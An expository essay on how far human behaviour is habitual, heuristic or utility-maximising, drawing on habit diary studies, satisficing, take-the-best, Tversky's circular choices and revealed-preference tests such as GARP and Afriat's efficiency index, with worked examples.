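William James, one of the founders of modern psychology, claimed that at least 99% of our activity is automatic and habitual, but he did not base this figure on a count (quoted in Carden and Wood, 2018). For *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) collected data by giving students at Texas A&M University watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. In one study, 70 students kept the diary for a day and recorded a single activity each time. In the other, 209 students kept it for up to two days and could list several activities at once.

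Wood and colleagues counted an activity as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same place. By this definition, 35% of the activities in the first study and 43% in the second were habits. They had expected the second figure to be higher, since people who can name only one activity, as in the first study, tend to name the one that needs their attention. Students in the first study were thinking about something else 60% of the time during habits, compared with 29% during other activities. In the second study, the figures were 51% and 36%.

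This definition leaves out the value of the result. A student who revises at the same desk every evening has a habit by this standard, though she will presumably stop when the exams are over. The diaries therefore show how much of students' lives is repetitive, and that students pay less attention to the repetitive parts, but we can't tell from them how much of the repetition would continue if its results were devalued.

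Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked people directly about automaticity. Six times a day for seven days, they prompted 105 adults in the UK and Australia to report what they were doing and how far they had started it out of habit, were carrying it out habitually and had intended it. People can carry out an action habitually without having started it out of habit, or the reverse. The commuter, for example, might decide after some thought to drive to a new restaurant, then change gear and check her mirrors without thinking. The researchers classed 65% of actions as started out of habit, 88% as carried out habitually and 76% as in line with intention. People started exercise out of habit more often than other activities, but carried it out habitually less often.

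The percentages add up to far more than 100 because the categories overlap. Rebar's *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* also reports that people intended 67% of their habitual actions, and that about one action in three was intentional but not habitual. These figures are consistent if the 67% refers to actions that people started out of habit. In that case, somewhat under half of all actions were both habitual and intended, and roughly a fifth (a third of 65%) were habitual but not intended. That fifth is the best candidate for behaviour that serves no aim of the person's, and it is much smaller than the headline figure of 65%.

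The change from 43% to 65% doesn't show that habits have increased since 2002, because the two studies measured different things. The newer figure also depends on the cut-off the researchers chose for counting an action as a habit. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) analysed what appear to be the same 105 people. Participants rated statements such as "I did without thinking" from 1 to 7, and their average rating was 4.34, barely above the midpoint. With so many ratings near the middle, a slightly stricter cut-off could exclude many of the actions counted as habits.

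Asking people has a more basic problem. To report that she began something without thinking, a person has to notice afterwards that a thought was missing. Even an accurate report may not mean that she would keep doing the same thing if its result changed. In de Wit's popcorn experiment, people with three days of training agreed more strongly than those with one day that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. Yet they were just as quick to stop pressing for the snack they no longer wanted, so their pressing was still goal-directed by the devaluation test.

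Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, devised a way to study everyday habits that doesn't depend entirely on such reports. They gave people a coloured cover for their front-door key and, after several weeks, exchanged it for a cover from a different key. A person who reaches for the old cover at her own front door is acting from habit, since she still wants to get in. Doing the same for every activity in a person's week would be much harder.

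### How people explain their habits

People's explanations of their own behaviour are a further source of error. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) compared what people said had caused their behaviour with what predicted it, in an online experiment on helping (809 adults) and a study of everyday coffee drinking (112 American college students). In both, habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but people's explanations emphasised the inner states.

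The coffee study shows how large the error can be. According to the trade publication Daily Coffee News, the students rated tiredness as about twice as influential as habit in their decisions to drink coffee. But when the researchers followed them for a week, the two were about equally influential.

Tiredness did affect how much coffee the students drank, so their explanations were partly right, but they misjudged how large its effect was. A student may also be right about why her habit began but wrong about why she is drinking coffee today. She may have started drinking it at nine o'clock because her first lecture made her sleepy, and now drink it at nine even when she is wide awake.

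This is a reason to give less weight to stated motives when inferring goals. Observers make a similar mistake when they see purposes in other agents' behaviour. If the people in Rebar's study shared the students' tendency, some of the 76% of actions they called intended may have been habits they supplied a motive for afterwards. The share of habitual actions that nobody intended could then be more than a fifth.

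### Whether habits optimise for anything

Even if two thirds of what people do begins out of habit, it doesn't follow that most human behaviour optimises for nothing. A person acting out of habit, in the strict sense, doesn't compare outcomes, so she isn't optimising at that moment. But how she acquired the habit also matters. As Carden and Wood put it, "Habits form as people pursue goals in daily life." For example, a commuter who carefully compared the roads before choosing one still benefits from that comparison when she later drives the route out of habit.

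Machine learning researchers distinguish direct optimisation, which searches for the best action afresh in every situation, from amortised optimisation, which does most of the computation beforehand and stores the result as a rule for choosing actions. The term "amortised" comes from spreading the cost of a purchase over the years of its use. A chess program that examines thousands of positions before each move is optimising directly, while a neural network trained on the results of such searches can suggest a good move without searching. Defenders of the view that human behaviour is mostly amortised agree that people pursue outcomes, often very effectively. They claim that people mostly do so with stored solutions, because calculating afresh takes too much computation.

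Whether it does cost too much depends on the case. Imagine that there is no bypass, and that the commuter could find out each morning whether the motorway was jammed, as it is one day in ten, and take the back road when it was. Instead of 24 minutes, her average would be

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 minutes

so perfect information would save her three minutes a day. If checking the traffic takes four minutes, she will get to work sooner by not checking. A commuter who cared about nothing except time would choose the habit.

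Deliberating can also make people perform worse. Rebar describes a 2017 study in which people with an incentive to do well tended to set their habits aside and pay attention to what they were doing. Those who deliberated performed worse than those who acted habitually.

The reply that habits are stored optimisation fails when circumstances change and the habit doesn't. After the bypass opens, the commuter loses nine minutes a day by staying on the motorway. If she switches within a week, she has lost 45 minutes and can reasonably be said to optimise her route with a short delay. If she is still on the motorway after 230 working days, she has lost more than 34 hours. Her original comparison explains how the habit began, but it no longer gives her a reason to keep it. Optimising includes changing one's actions when their scores change, so a habit counts as part of an optimising process only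 if something prompts the person to revise it, such as a monthly look at the map, a colleague's remark or irritation at being late. The same question arises for trained AI systems, including language models, and researchers can test them in a similar way.

The reply also fails for habits that stored the wrong objective. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes people as automatically repeating what has often been rewarded in a given context. Those rewards may not match what the person wants overall. Someone who wants to lose weight may still snack every evening, because snacking has given her a reliable, immediate reward for years. In a sense she did optimise, since the habit reliably gets her something sweet, but an observer who inferred her goals from the result would be mistaken about what she wants.

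Other habits may never have served an aim. Wood and colleagues allow that some behaviour becomes well learned as an unintended by-product of another sequence of actions. In *Impulsivity and compulsivity are differentially associated with automaticity and routine*, Ersche, Ward and colleagues (2019) surveyed 533 American adults about two kinds of habit. They distinguish routines, such as buying the same foods from the same shop, which often have a purpose, from automatic behaviour that the surroundings trigger for no particular purpose, such as finishing a packet of biscuits just because it is there. The two tendencies were only weakly correlated (about 0.3), so people with many routines do not necessarily eat whatever is in front of them. However, almost all the questions about automatic behaviour concerned food, and eating biscuits brings some reward, so the survey is better evidence that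 people's habits differ in kind than that many of them are pointless.

We can't tell which of these descriptions fits the commuter from her daily drive alone. If she learned the route from a colleague in her first week, the stored solution may be his, and he may have lived in a different part of town. She might also have noticed that it got her to work by nine and looked no further. In that case she was satisficing, taking an option because it was good enough, before the route became a habit.

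## Telling rules of thumb from maximisation

A commuter who settles on the first road that gets her to work by nine is using a heuristic, a simple rule for choosing that ignores some of the available information. Unlike a strict habit, this rule depends on results, because she would have kept looking if the road had got her in at half past nine. An observer can tell a heuristic from maximisation only in situations where the two lead to different choices.

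### Satisficing in a flat search

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that economists expected a rational person to attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank them all and work out which option did best. He saw no evidence that people make these calculations in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, then look for an option that leads to a satisfactory one, which takes much less work. In chess, he estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves could go about 10²⁴ ways, but in the two positions he tried, someone looking for a clearly good move needed to examine fewer than 100 of them.

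Suppose the commuter's firm relocates and she needs a flat near the new office. Suppose also that flats are worth between £0 and £1,000 to her after subtracting the rent, and that she takes the first one she views that is worth at least £700. Five flats are on the market, worth £550, £720, £640, £900 and £810. She takes the £720 flat if she views them in that order, and the £810 flat if she views them in reverse.

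She has the same five options both times. If she were maximising a fixed utility function that ranks the flats by these values, she would pick the £900 flat in either order, so such a function can't explain the difference. Simon had made the role of order explicit in a 1953 draft of the paper, where the person selects the first satisfactory option she evaluates.

A maximiser, like a satisficer, can show an order effect. If each landlord wants an answer on the spot, she may take the £720 flat because she doesn't know what is coming next. The test therefore works best when all the flats stay available and she loses nothing by continuing to look.

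One could also say that her utility function has only two values, 1 for a satisfactory flat and 0 for any other. Simon himself wrote the rule this way. Three of the flats then tie for first place, and she maximises by taking any of them. To check this, an observer could offer her the £720 and £900 flats side by side. If she reliably takes the better one, she is not indifferent between them, and the two-valued function is wrong.

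### Take-the-best

A rule that ignores information can still give good answers. In 1996 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a heuristic called take-the-best, for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. Their main example was deciding which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using cues such as whether a city is the national capital or has a university. The rule has four steps:

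1. Rank the cues by how often they pick the larger city when they distinguish between two cities at all.
2. Compare the two cities on the best cue.
3. If the cue favours one city, choose that city and stop.
4. If it doesn't, try the next cue, and guess if the cues run out.

Suppose neither city is the capital, and the next cue on the list is whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one does, take-the-best picks it, even if the other has a university and a better railway station.

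In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue and adds up the results. They used 20 sets of real data on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates, and fitted each method to half of the cases in each set. On those cases regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On the other half, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Take-the-best also used fewer cues, an average of 2.4 against 7.7 for regression.

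The likely reason is that regression estimates many weights from few cases, so some of them reflect accidents of the sample. Take-the-best estimates only an order, which leaves less room for this error. It also loses little when the cues differ greatly in importance. If four cues should have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three together can never outweigh the first, so ignoring them makes no difference.

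In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love found that giving less weight to uncertain cues generally worked better than ignoring them completely. Even so, the 1999 result means that good judgement is weak evidence of elaborate calculation. To find out how someone judges cities, an observer should use pairs in which the best cue favours one city and all the others favour its rival.

### Circular choices

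Amos Tversky designed an experiment on this principle, with choices in which a suspected rule would lead people to contradict themselves. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he offered Harvard undergraduates pairs of gambles from the following set.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
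| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore small differences in chance and pick the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but to pick the likelier win when the chances were far apart. Someone who follows this rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a. No utility function over the gambles can represent these preferences, because the number for a would have to be higher than itself.

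Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose first choices showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. People don't always choose the same way twice, so he counted a student as preferring whichever gamble the student took more than half the time. The first student took a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight had circular preferences by this measure, and the circularity was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. One student described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had formulated it, but doubted that it could lead to contradictions.

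Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object to counting majorities. They imagine an academic who meets her student three times a week, each time after teaching in a different building, and always chooses the nearer of two meeting places. She ranks places A, B and C in the order ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Her majority choices form a cycle even though each day's ranking is transitive.

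Varying preferences can't explain every pattern, however. If someone has a transitive ranking at each moment, then whenever she prefers x to y and y to z she also prefers x to z. It follows that

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

where P is the proportion of the time that she makes each choice. Tversky's first student took a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%, so by this inequality he should have taken a over e at least 30% of the time. He did so only 15% of the time. But with 20 choices per pair, some of the gap could be luck. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that departures as large as this student's would arise about one time in three even if his underlying preferences always satisfied the inequality.

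By their test, only one of Tversky's eight students violated the condition significantly. They also examined 107 datasets that pooled choices across people and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and added two sets of gambles. One person violated the condition significantly, on two of the three sets.

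This didn't settle the matter. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications to see how well various transitive and intransitive models accounted for each person's choices. The first student's choices were about a tenth as probable under varying transitive preferences as under a model with no restrictions. Three of the studies had not screened their participants. In Regenwetter's, only one person in 18 made choices that strongly supported a model that breaks the inequality, but in the other two, 19 people out of 59 did. A sizeable minority may therefore have circular preferences over these gambles, though the proportion varies widely between studies.

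Even so, most of these people don't seem to follow Tversky's rule. Ranyard and colleagues found that a model in which people weigh the difference in chance against the difference in prize usually did better than one in which they ignore small differences. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people whose choices fitted any rule of Tversky's type. Someone can take everything into account and still choose in a circle if one large difference in chance counts for more with her than the small differences that make it up do together. Circular choices are therefore evidence against a fixed utility function, but they aren't necessarily evidence that someone is using a shortcut.

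Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right about most people, their finding doesn't show that people have a fixed utility function either. The academic's ranking changes each day, so her student can predict her choice only if he knows her timetable. Nobody has such a timetable for people choosing between gambles.

### Goals without the obvious steps

Anna Salamon's *Humans are not automatically strategic* is about careers and ambitions, which people care about far more than gambles on a spinner. She observes that people who state a goal often skip the obvious steps towards it, such as asking exactly what they want, finding out how others have achieved it, or trying several methods and tracking which one works. She discusses another writer's example of a man who wants only to become the best comedian ever, and who prepares by watching repeats of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*.

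Salamon says people tell themselves stories about what they are aiming for, look for activities that suit the role, and sometimes feel disappointed when they fail. She thinks no hidden motive is needed to explain why they pursue their goals so badly. An eight-year-old fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones. Most ways of trying to become a comedian also fail, and she thinks neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough towards the few that work.

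This observation comes from everyday life, and she doesn't measure how often people leave out such steps or how much they lose by it. Some of her cases may also involve a second goal. A later essay, *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition*, mentions people who say they want to get fit but stick to activities that are fun and sociable. Perhaps they want fun and company as well as fitness. We could test this by telling them about a class that is just as enjoyable but better exercise. If they switch, they do care about fitness but needed someone else to find the class.

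### When thinking has a cost

A defender of optimisation can reply that all these rules save effort, and that effort is worth saving. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources, an idea known as resource rationality. In its simplest form, the value of a rule is

expected utility of what the rule selects − expected cost of using the rule

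and the rational rule is the one with the highest value among those that a person's mind can carry out. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that models of this kind can reconcile people's most impressive mental abilities with their apparent irrationality.

The flat search shows how a satisficing rule can be the best policy. Suppose the commuter doesn't know which flats are on the market, each new one is equally likely to be worth anything from £0 to £1,000 to her, and each viewing costs her £20 in time and fares. If she has found a flat worth £800, the next one has a one in five chance of being better, and would then be worth £100 more on average. The expected gain from another viewing is therefore £20, exactly what it costs. So she should keep looking until she finds a flat worth at least £800.

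Her best policy is to take the first flat worth at least £800. On average she will view five flats, at a cost of £100, and get one worth £900, which leaves her with £800. If she instead viewed 20 flats and took the best, she could expect one worth about £952 but would spend £400 on viewings, leaving £552. If she had to fix the number of viewings in advance, six would be best, leaving about £737.

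This example is about the effort of viewing flats, but the same reasoning applies to the effort of thinking. In Tversky's experiment, a student who took the larger prize from two neighbouring gambles gave up at most 12 cents in expected winnings. Only one of the 80 choices in each session counted for money, so the average loss was at most 0.15 cents per choice, too little to justify almost any effort. This would explain a rule that ignores small differences well, but it is less convincing if, as Ranyard and colleagues found, most of those with circular preferences were weighing both chance and prize.

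Working out the £800 threshold also takes thought. If the commuter had to decide how much thought to give to that, and then how much to give to that decision, and so on, she would never start viewing flats. Resource rationality doesn't require these further decisions. She might have arrived at a good threshold through experience, much as a habit can preserve the result of an earlier comparison. She can then use an optimal rule without optimising.

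### Measuring the cost independently

If we can choose the cost after seeing the behaviour, almost any rule will turn out to be optimal. The commuter's original threshold was £700. At that level another viewing has a three in ten chance of finding something better, by £150 on average, so her threshold is perfect if a viewing costs her £45. A threshold of £400 is perfect if a viewing costs £180. In general, a threshold of t pounds is optimal when the cost is

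(1,000 − t)² ÷ 2,000

so there is a cost to justify every threshold from £0 to £1,000. Saying that she chose optimally given her costs is then no more informative than the utility function that gives 1 to whatever an agent does.

*Resource-rational analysis* starts from a similar problem, that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given observation. Assuming that people use their limited resources well narrows the possibilities, but only if there is independent evidence of what the limits are.

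For the flat search, this evidence is fairly easy to get. Suppose a viewing takes the commuter an hour and a half, she regularly accepts overtime at £12 an hour but no less, and the bus costs £2. A viewing then costs her £20, and her threshold should be £800. Her actual threshold of £700 is too low, but the error matters little because it leaves her with about £783 on average instead of £800. A threshold of £400 would leave her with about £667, which is harder to excuse.

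The observer can also change the cost of searching. If landlords start offering video tours that cost her only £5 each, her threshold should rise to £900. Someone who still takes the first flat worth £700 is not adjusting her rule to that cost. In Simon's draft, people adjust less exactly, raising their standards when satisfactory options are easy to find and lowering them when they are hard to find. A person who does this could end up close to the best threshold without calculating it.

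Researchers can use money to measure how much people want to avoid mental effort. In 2013 Andrew Westbrook, Daria Kester and Todd Braver let people choose between a demanding memory task and an easier one that paid less. The amount of money people would give up to avoid the harder task shows how much they minded the effort. Researchers could use this amount to predict which rule a person will follow in another task, although people may mind the effort of a memory test more or less than the effort of comparing flats.

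The would-be comedian is a difficult case for resource rationality. Asking a working comedian how to start would take an hour, while he spends years watching cartoons. A defender could say that he dreads asking, or that the idea has never occurred to him and so isn't among the strategies available to him. Either might be true, but each needs its own evidence. Otherwise it is just another assumption added afterwards to fit his behaviour. A friend could suggest the conversation and offer to arrange it. If he goes and then changes how he practises, he was pursuing his goal with a poor idea of how to reach it. If he has no objection to the meeting but stays at home watching *Garfield*, becoming a comedian probably has little to do with why he watches it.

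## Testing whether choices fit one utility function

Offering the would-be comedian a meeting tests whether he has one particular goal. Economists have a test that doesn't require guessing the goal first. They take a record of what someone bought and at what prices, and check whether a single utility function could account for all the purchases. The function must give each purchase at least as high a number as anything else the person could have afforded at the time.

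### Revealed preference from Samuelson to Afriat

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a consistency rule for purchases, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first, so she should not buy the second when she can afford the first. The rule compares only two baskets at a time, so it can miss someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, as some of Tversky's students did with gambles. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of any length. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces the idea from there through Sydney Afriat's central theorem of 1967 and Hal Varian's testing procedures of 1982 to recent experiments on language models.

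To state the modern version, let x_t be the basket that the shopper buys on occasion t, and p_t the list of prices on that occasion. The cost of any basket x at those prices is p_t · x, which means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up. We can then define two relations between baskets:

x_t R x_s if p_t · x_t ≥ p_t · x_s

x_t P x_s if p_t · x_t > p_t · x_s

The first says that she bought x_t when x_s cost no more, and the second that she bought x_t when x_s cost strictly less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, says that there is no chain

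x_1 R x_2 R … R x_K with x_K P x_1.

In words, if a chain of purchases reveals that she finds one basket at least as good as another, she never buys the second when the first is strictly cheaper.

The strict relation assumes that she would have liked a little more of something, which economists call non-satiation. If the other basket was cheaper, she could have bought it and used the money left over to buy a little more. The basket she chose must therefore be better than the cheaper one, and not just equally good. Without non-satiation, no purchases could fail the test, because a utility function that gives every basket the same number would fit them all (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

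Afriat's theorem says that, for any finite set of purchases, these three statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t) for every pair of occasions s and t.
- There is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function U such that U(x_t) ≥ U(x) for every basket x that she could have afforded on occasion t.

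It is easy to see why a maximiser must satisfy GARP. Each R in a chain means that utility does not rise from one basket to the next, and the final P would mean that the first basket has less utility than itself. The surprising part is the converse, that satisfying GARP is enough for a utility function to exist. The numbers in the second statement show how to build one. We can read u_t as the utility of the basket she bought and λ_t as the extra utility she would get from one more pound on that occasion. The function is then

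U(x) = the minimum over t of [u_t + λ_t p_t · (x − x_t)].

A utility function is concave if, roughly, each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before. Requiring concavity doesn't make the test harder to pass. If someone would rather have all apples or all pears than a mixture, her true utility function isn't concave, but some concave function will fit a finite record of her purchases just as well, so the test can't detect her dislike of mixtures.

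### A shopper who contradicts herself

Suppose a shopper has £10 a week to spend on apples and pears. In the first week apples cost £2 a kilo and pears £1, and she buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears, written (4, 2). In the second week the prices are swapped and she buys (2, 4).

| Week | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| First, prices (2, 1) | £10, bought | £8 |
| Second, prices (1, 2) | £8 | £10, bought |

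Each week, she could have bought the other week's basket for £8. Her first purchase so reveals that she prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4), and her second reveals the opposite. The inequalities in Afriat's theorem lead to the same contradiction, because they require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. No utility function that always rises with a little more fruit fits her two purchases.

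GARP gives only a yes or a no, so a slip of a few pence counts as a failure just as much as a wild reversal does. In 1973 Afriat proposed a way to measure the size of a violation, now called the critical cost efficiency index. We choose a number e between 0 and 1 and say that a purchase reveals a preference over another basket only if that basket cost no more than e times what she spent:

x_t R(e) x_s if e × (p_t · x_t) ≥ p_t · x_s.

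The strict relation changes in the same way. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. Our shopper spent £10 each week and the rejected basket cost £8, so she contradicts herself whenever 10e is more than 8. When e is 0.8, each comparison is a tie and the contradiction disappears, so her index is 0.8.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain the number in terms of overspending. Suppose the shopper has some utility function that always favours more fruit. If it ranks (4, 2) at least as high as (2, 4), then in the second week she could have bought something at least as good for £8. If it ranks (2, 4) higher, she could have saved £2 in the first week. So whatever her utility function is, she overspent by at least 20% of her budget in at least one week. There is also a function on which she never overspent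 by more than that. If a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears have a utility of

the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b,

both her baskets score 8, and the cheapest way to get a score of 8 costs £8 in either week.

Researchers often describe an index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to this description because the index guarantees a saving of that size on only one occasion. In his example, someone makes two purchases costing 1 each. At the other occasion's prices, one basket would have cost 0.8 and the other 0.5. The index is 0.8, because weakening the milder of the two conflicting comparisons is enough to remove the contradiction. But buying each basket on the other occasion would have cost 1.3 instead of 2, a saving of 35%. Echenique recommends Polisson and Quah's more careful wording, so he and they disagree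 more about how useful the index is than about what it means.

His other objection is more damaging to comparisons between people. He imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, each with two sets of tastes. Alice follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both have an index of 0.8, because the index depends on how severe the contradictions are, not how many choices they involve. Houtman and Maks proposed another measure in 1985, the number of choices in the largest mutually consistent set. Alice scores 9 out of 10 on this measure and Bob scores 5. But it ignores the size of an inconsistency, so a choice that is off by a penny counts the same as one that is off by a lot. It therefore makes sense to report both measures.

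### How often random choices would pass

Someone who picked baskets at random might also satisfy GARP. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced a standard check for this. Economists simulate consumers who choose at random among the baskets that exactly use up each budget. The test's power against random choice is the proportion of these consumers who violate GARP.

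We can work out the power of the fruit test exactly. In the first week the shopper can buy anything from 0 to 5 kilos of apples and spend the rest on pears. With a kilos of apples, her basket would cost

a + 2(10 − 2a) = 20 − 3a pounds

at the second week's prices. That is less than £10 only if a is more than 3⅓, which happens one time in three if she chooses at random. By symmetry, her random purchase in the second week is cheaper at the first week's prices one time in three as well. She violates GARP only if both happen, so the power is one in nine, and a random shopper passes eight times out of nine. A pass on this test tells us almost nothing.

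More observations help. Suppose the same two sets of prices each come up five times. A random shopper now passes only if all five of her purchases at one set of prices are outside the range that causes trouble. The probability that this happens for at least one of the two sets is

1 − (1 − (2/3)⁵)² ≈ 0.25.

With ten purchases at each set of prices it falls to about 0.03. But if the shopper's budget rises every week while prices stay the same, more observations won't help. Each new basket costs more than she had to spend in any earlier week, so she can't contradict herself however she divides the money.

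Allowing for small errors also makes a test easier to pass. If we count any index of at least 0.9 as a pass in the two-week test, random shoppers pass about 93% of the time instead of 89%. An index of 0.9 could be impressive in a long experiment with budgets that cross many times, so an index means little until we know how random choices would score on the same budgets.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, build this comparison into the test by making random behaviour the null hypothesis, the one that the data must overturn. The usual test assumes that the consumer maximises utility and looks for a contradiction, so a short or uninformative record counts in her favour. In their test it doesn't, because her choices must fit utility maximisation better than random choices would.

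### An experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a test with high power on 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide points between a blue account and a red one. For each decision, the computer drew a new budget line at random, which set how many points the person had to give up in one account to gain a point in the other. The computer then chose one of the two accounts to count, with equal chances. At the end, it picked one of the 25 rounds and paid the person €1 for every four points in the account that had counted.

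The accounts take the place of apples and pears. Someone who dislikes risk will put similar amounts in both, while someone who cares only about the average payment will put everything in whichever is cheaper. Both policies can satisfy GARP, and so can any policy in between that reflects a stable attitude to risk.

The average index was 0.881. Only 22.8% of people had no violations, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian suggested. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random from budget lines drawn in the same way. All of them violated GARP, so the test had the maximum possible power to detect random choice, and their average index was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. On average, about 22 of each real participant's 25 choices were consistent with one another by Houtman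 and Maks's measure.

People with higher incomes or more education were somewhat more consistent, and older people less so. After adjustment for other characteristics, the oldest group's average index was about 5 percentage points lower than the youngest group's. The average was 0.954 in an earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, which used 50 budget lines instead of 25. People in general may therefore be less consistent than those tested in university laboratories.

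Choi and colleagues also compared the wealth of 517 households with the index of the person who looked after each household's finances. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structure, those with an index one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth. In other versions of the analysis, the figure was between 15% and 19%. The relationship changed little when they took account of past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. They conclude that the index reflects a decision-making ability that also matters outside the experiment.

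The evidence for this is suggestive. When the researchers analysed wealth in euros instead of its logarithm, the result just missed the usual 5% level of significance. Wealth could also be partly a cause of consistency, because managing money might make people better at dividing points between risky accounts. Even so, a score from 25 small decisions would be unlikely to predict wealth at all if it measured only how carefully people used the mouse.

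### Passing by following a rule

High power rules out random choice as the explanation for a pass, but a simple rule is much harder to rule out. Another shopper might put half her £10 in an envelope for apples and half in an envelope for pears, whatever the prices. She buys (2.5, 5) in the first week and (5, 2.5) in the second. Each basket would have cost £12.50 in the other week, so she satisfies GARP.

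She would satisfy it at any prices and over any number of weeks, because she behaves exactly like someone who maximises x times y, where x and y are the quantities of the two fruits. If p and q are their prices, then

xy = (px)(qy) ÷ pq.

The shopper can't change the prices, so maximising xy means maximising the product of the two amounts spent. For a fixed total, that product is largest when the amounts are equal. With £10, spending £5 on each gives a product of 25, while spending £6 and £4 gives 24. A fixed 70–30 split also passes, because it maximises x^0.7 times y^0.3.

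The envelope shopper might have copied her rule from her mother and never compared two baskets. If so, she isn't optimising, even though a well-behaved utility function describes all her purchases. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that participants may satisfy GARP because they handle a complicated problem with a simple rule, and that the preferences this reveals may not be their true ones.

Her purchases also don't single out one utility function. The function from the first shopper's case, the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b, fits both of her weeks as well as xy does. But the two functions rank some baskets she hasn't bought differently. Under xy, (3, 3) scores 9 and (1, 8) scores 8, so (3, 3) ranks higher. Under the other function they score 9 and 10, so (1, 8) ranks higher. More purchases at new prices would narrow the possibilities, but researchers who want a particular function need further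 assumptions, including about noise in people's choices.

A bulk discount would distinguish her rule from maximising xy. Suppose both fruits cost £1 a kilo, but apples are half price after the fifth kilo. Someone maximising xy would buy 7.5 kilos of apples and 3.75 of pears, for a product of about 28. The envelope shopper would still buy 5 kilos of each, for a product of 25. If she knows about the offer and keeps to her envelopes, she isn't maximising xy, though her earlier purchases were all consistent with doing so.

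Passing doesn't show that an objective is sensible either. Someone in the Dutch experiment who put every point in the blue account would have scored a perfect 1, because her choices maximised blue points. But the two accounts were equally likely to count, so whenever red points were cheaper, she could have had the same chance of a larger payment by choosing red. Only 29 people almost always put all their points in the same account. To detect milder forms of the mistake, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a copy in which the colours were swapped, then tested the combined set. Anyone who had put fewer points in the cheaper account now had inconsistent choices. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

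### What to conclude from a result

If someone passes a test that random choices would almost always fail, her choices have a stable pattern that at least one utility function describes. We can use this pattern to predict what she will do at similar prices. The test does not show whether she has that function as an objective. To find that out, we need to make changes like the discount on apples.

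Choi and colleagues note that no natural threshold determines when a person is close enough to count as a maximiser, so a near pass needs a benchmark, such as random choice. On their budget lines, an index of 0.93 is much better than random choice usually achieves, but in the two-week fruit test, nine in ten random shoppers would do at least as well. Even on a powerful test, a person who scores slightly below 1 may have a stable objective and make small mistakes, may be unable to tell similar baskets apart, or may be following a rule that happens to resemble maximisation on most of the budgets.

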